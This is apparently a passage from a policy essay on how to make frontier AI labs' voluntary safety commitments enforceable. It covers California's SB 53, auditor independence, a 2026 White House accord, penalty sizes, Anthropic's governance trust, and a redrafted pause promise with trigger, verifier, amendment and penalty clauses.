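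Competitors who agree to hold back products may also break antitrust law, and AI companies have asked for an exemption. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has doubted the sincerity of companies that seek both more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. A lab might make both requests because it wants to slow down together with its rivals, or because it wants a cartel. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that labs can already legally do more joint safety work than the debate suggests. If he is right, a lab that drops a safeguard because its rivals lack it should be able to explain how it tried to reach an agreement with them.

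### Who may change or interpret the promise

SB 53 lets a lab change its framework first and explain afterwards, so outsiders can't object before the change takes effect. Requiring advance notice would give them time to do so. If Anthropic had been required to give 90 days' notice, the narrowing of its ASL-3 security standard on May 14, 2025 would have taken effect on August 12. Anthropic would have had to meet the old standard to release Claude Opus 4 in May, or else delay the release.

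Requiring outside consent can block a badly timed change, while requiring notice only makes it embarrassing. But labs often need to change their tests, and a slow or timid overseer could leave them with bad ones. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) partly solves this problem for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer can submit a plan for how a device will change after it goes on sale, and once the agency approves the plan, changes within it need no new application. Rost rates the FDA's accountability as strong, and the agency can recall a product if things go wrong. A lab could similarly agree in advance that it may replace a test with a harder one at any time but needs consent to lower a threshold.

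Disputes over wording need a quicker answer than a court can give. Credit derivatives, for example, are contracts that pay out when a borrower defaults. When traders disagree about whether a default has occurred under the contract's terms, a standing committee of banks and investors decides, often within days. The weakness is that some members may have a financial stake in the result.

A panel of this kind could have settled the dispute over OpenAI's coding model before the launch. It could have decided whether the words "in conjunction with" limited the safeguards requirement mostly by reading the text, with little confidential information. The later dispute about missing risk tiers would have been harder to settle, because the answer depends partly on OpenAI's internal assessments.

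How much a panel helps also depends on who can bring a case and what the panel can decide. If only the lab can submit questions, it will choose convenient ones. Meta agreed to follow its Oversight Board's rulings on individual social media posts but not the board's policy recommendations, so it can lose a case and still keep the rule that led to it.

### Who chooses the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, some polluting factories must hire private auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 of these factories. About half kept the usual system, in which a factory chooses and pays its own auditor. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the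 measurements.

Under the usual system, in which factories chose and paid their auditors, auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. Assigned auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories in their group went on to pollute less. Several things changed at once, so it isn't clear how much each one mattered. Chimney smoke is also much easier to measure a second time than the risk of an AI catastrophe. Still, this is strong evidence that the same kind of auditor behaves differently when the client no longer chooses and pays them.

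### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight in the two-page text:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, in training and in use
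- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an external auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes what they identify

Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no way of enforcing the commitments, Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

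The accord had no dates until early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have now accepted. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee.

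The dates are an improvement, because in January anyone can ask each company who its auditor is. But a company can meet all five deadlines by appointing people, publishing a plan, writing standards and holding a meeting. No deadline requires an auditor to finish anything. Institutional theory predicts that organizations will adopt visible structures like these most readily, whether or not those structures change the work.

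The deadlines are also in an odd order, because companies must hire their auditors a month before they need to have the standards that the auditors will presumably check. Auditors who have nothing to check yet may end up helping to write the standards. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns about this kind of conflict, in which a firm assesses controls it helped design. Desai also points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's company sells accredited assessments and would gain from stricter definitions, but that doesn't make the omissions less serious. The companies also still choose their own auditors, which seems to be what went wrong in the Gujarat system.

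Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the pact leaves the companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the pact a positive step in many ways but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. The companies have promised more than they did in 2023 in at least one respect, since they have agreed to let an outside auditor assess whether their controls work. That could narrow a means-ends gap if the auditor tries to break those controls rather than reading documents about them.

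On Bovens's test, the board gets the information and hears the explanation, but nobody outside the company can impose a consequence. The FTC could pursue a company that falsely claimed to have an independent auditor. Ferguson is also a vice chair of the task force that agreed on the dates, so he will know what the companies promised. But Trump didn't include the FTC when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of the models.

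Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report on each commitment six months after making it. For the accord, that would be the end of March 2027. A useful report would name the auditor, state what the auditor examined and left out, and give the main findings.

### How large a penalty would have to be

A fine deters a company that cares only about money if the fine, multiplied by the chance of paying it, is more than the company expects to gain. The figures below are illustrative. The middle column uses the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53.

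| Chance of having to pay | Largest gain a $1 million fine deters | Fine needed to deter a $50 million gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $50,000 | $1 billion |
| 50% | $500,000 | $100 million |
| 90% | $900,000 | About $56 million |

With a 50 percent chance of detection, California would have to prove 100 separate violations to deter a gain of $50 million, and releasing a leading model a few weeks early could easily be worth more than that. Inspection is valuable because, as the table also shows, raising the chance of detection from 5 to 50 percent deters as much as making the fine ten times larger. A larger fine would also do more to frighten an honest lab that might misread a sentence in its own commitments.

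Damage to a lab's reputation can exceed the fine. For a lab with $10 billion in yearly revenue, a 1 percent drop for a year after a breach would mean $100 million less in sales, though a smaller loss in profit. But sales would drop only if customers heard about the breach, understood it and cared. Shareholders mostly didn't punish companies that announced buybacks and never made them, and a missing evaluation may be harder to understand than a missing buyback.

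A court order can reduce the gain itself. If the $50 million would come in evenly over three months, a judge who made the lab withdraw the model after one month would leave it with about $17 million. The lab would also face harsher treatment if it broke the order later, as Facebook found. But courts are slow, and the lab may have replaced the model by the time a judge rules.

A forfeitable bond, like a fine, deters a lab only if the expected loss exceeds what the lab would gain by breaking its commitment, and the money must be available when the bond is forfeited. American coal companies must post bonds to guarantee that they will restore the land they mine, but some states let large companies back the bonds with only their own finances. When Peabody Energy and Arch Coal went bankrupt in 2016, these guarantees proved to be worth little. An AI lab's bond should therefore be cash or a bank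 guarantee.

Labs also face ordinary liability for harm. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face incident, and that Anthropic warned investors about "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Liability has one advantage over penalties for breaking a promise, because a lab can't avoid it by promising nothing.

### Why enforcement rewards vague text

One lab's framework might promise to get an outsider's approval before releasing a model, while another's promises to "consider" the lab's safeguards. If both labs release similar models without that approval, only the first has broken its framework under SB 53, even though it made the better promise.

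WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a client note written after Democrats won control of Congress, advises companies to "think carefully before making voluntary commitments" and to check that their commitments match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. The advice on consistency is good for outsiders, but cautious lawyers will often follow it by deleting a company's firmest commitments.

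Labs can also limit their legal exposure by writing one document for the state and another for everyone else, as OpenAI and Anthropic have both done. If a court agreed that only OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework counts under SB 53, OpenAI could break a requirement in its older Preparedness Framework, such as the one in dispute over its coding model, without violating its legal duty to follow the framework that counts. But OpenAI has said that both documents describe its practices, which would make it harder to persuade a court that only one counts.

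Anthropic's legal document is its Frontier Compliance Framework, which Nathan Calvin criticized as weaker than the Responsible Scaling Policy. Having two documents lets researchers try out ambitious rules, but readers who confuse the two may think those rules have legal force. Each lab could remove most of the confusion by publishing a single page that lists where its voluntary policy is stricter than its legal one and explains why.

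Legislators could also set a minimum level of detail by requiring every framework to contain a measurable trigger, a named verifier and a procedure for amendments, while leaving the lab to choose the numbers. This fits fairly well with the American Enterprise Institute's view that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. Labs would probably choose numbers that are easy to meet, but outsiders could compare them, which they can't do with a promise to "consider" something. The state could also offer smaller penalties to labs that report their own breaches, as the Environmental Protection Agency does for factories, which would make precise promises less risky.

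In the Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say the choices California has to make early include how much detail to require in frameworks, which companies to cover, and how to sort incident reports. They want the state to develop more capable evaluators, make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

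This advice suits California's current law. A $1 million fine won't deter much, but the state can still learn a lot, and better evaluators would raise the chance of detection and help with gaps between means and ends. The advice on incidents is also well supported, because the Hugging Face break-in fell below the reporting threshold. The state may lack the staff, though, because it needs the same experts as the labs, which can pay more. One of the report's writers has since joined the California office that receives incident reports.

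California could also make better use of material labs already produce. Williams and Freund note that the information in Anthropic's Risk Reports looks broadly consistent with what SB 53 requires companies to report every quarter. Officials could compare the public and confidential versions of these reports, as METR did, and ask about the differences.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

A lab can also try to bind itself through its own governance. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's board, and its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. The seven co-founders, through a company of their own, hold a share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost all other matters, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (October 2026). Their control ends if fewer than three of them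 remain in that company for 90 days.

Under this structure, ordinary shareholders couldn't vote out Anthropic's leaders for delaying a model to improve its safety. But shareholders also couldn't vote them out for releasing a model that the leaders had promised to hold back. The founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which weakens the financial motive for breaking a promise. They might still break one because they believe Anthropic does the most good at the frontier.

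So any enforcement has to come mainly from the trust, which can do more than request outside reviews. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its model adds little to the risk others already create, the trust and the board must both approve the Risk Report. Requiring a second approval makes sense here because a self-interested lab would find that argument the most tempting.

Trustees who disliked a release would have to replace directors and hope the new ones acted in time. OpenAI's history suggests how hard that can be. In November 2023 its nonprofit board used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. A pause that threatened the value of employees' stock could provoke a similar revolt, though the 2023 dispute wasn't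 about a pause commitment.

Although the trust's powers have no end date, Anthropic can also amend them. Anthropic removed the pause commitment under a procedure that required its board to consult the trust, and what the trustees said isn't known outside the company. Outsiders would have better reason to rely on the trust if it published its objections, or if Anthropic needed its consent to weaken the Responsible Scaling Policy.

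### Redrafting a vague pause promise

The sentence below isn't a quotation, but several labs have written something like it.

> If a model reaches a dangerous level of capability before adequate safeguards are ready, we may put its release on hold.

This promise is worded so that no lab could break it. The version below adds a trigger, a verifier, an amendment rule and a consequence. Its numbers are placeholders that specialists would need to set.

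> (1) We will test whether novices who use a new model complete at least 50 percent more steps of a harmless laboratory exercise than novices who use a search engine. If they do, we will not release the model until its safeguards against biological misuse have withstood 500 hours of expert attack. If the result is unclear, we will wait 90 days, publish what we know, and may then release the model. (2) An outside evaluator will run both tests, publish the verdicts and settle disputes about this wording. A public body will choose the evaluator and pay it from a fund that all frontier labs support. (3) We may strengthen this promise at any time. A change that weakens the promise will take effect 90 days after we publish the change and will not apply to a model already in training, unless the evaluator agrees that the change corrects a mistake. (4) If we break this promise, we will withdraw the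 model, give up all revenue it has earned by then, and forfeit $100 million that an independent trustee holds.

The trigger covers only one danger, because a test for biological weapons reveals little about cyberattacks. The comparison with a search engine measures what the model adds, and the attack on the safeguards checks whether they work, so the promise also addresses means-ends decoupling. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on Anthropic's version 3.0, would object that such trials are too slow and ambiguous to support a strict rule. The 90-day limit is a concession to that argument, though Karnofsky might reply that a lab could lose most of its lead even in 90 days. The lab could keep training and doing research in the meantime, but then the promise would not protect against theft of the model or accidents inside the company.

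The verifier would help with one of Karnofsky's complaints, that he felt pressure to conclude that models lacked dangerous abilities. An evaluator that the lab neither chose nor pays should feel less of that pressure. Anthropic has argued that broad outside review isn't feasible yet because no well-established organizations exist to do it. Williams and Freund reply that a lab could help create such organizations by committing to use them. That seems right, though the first few reviews might be poor.

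The amendment rule delays changes that favor the lab. Starting a training run fixes the rules for that model, so the lab can't on its own use a newly found flaw to change its promise just before launch. Karnofsky would say that rules written this early will contain mistakes, as he thinks the ASL-3 standard did about insiders. Under the redraft, Anthropic could have asked the evaluator to approve that correction at once. If the evaluator had refused, Anthropic would have had to delay Claude Opus 4, a serious setback if the evaluator was wrong.

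The penalty relies on violations being easy to detect. The public can see a release and read the evaluator's verdict, so the chance of getting caught is close to 100 percent, and the penalty only has to exceed what the lab gains from the violation. Because nobody can estimate that gain well in advance, the lab gives up the model's revenue as well as a fixed sum. The fixed sum covers benefits that outlast the model, such as customers who stay.

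Karnofsky thinks public goals and the fear of embarrassment can achieve much of what these four clauses would, with less burden. He also expects rivals to carry on when one lab stops, and the clauses don't prevent that. A lab that signed them alone would bear the whole burden, so a sensible board would probably refuse unless a law imposed the same terms on its competitors.
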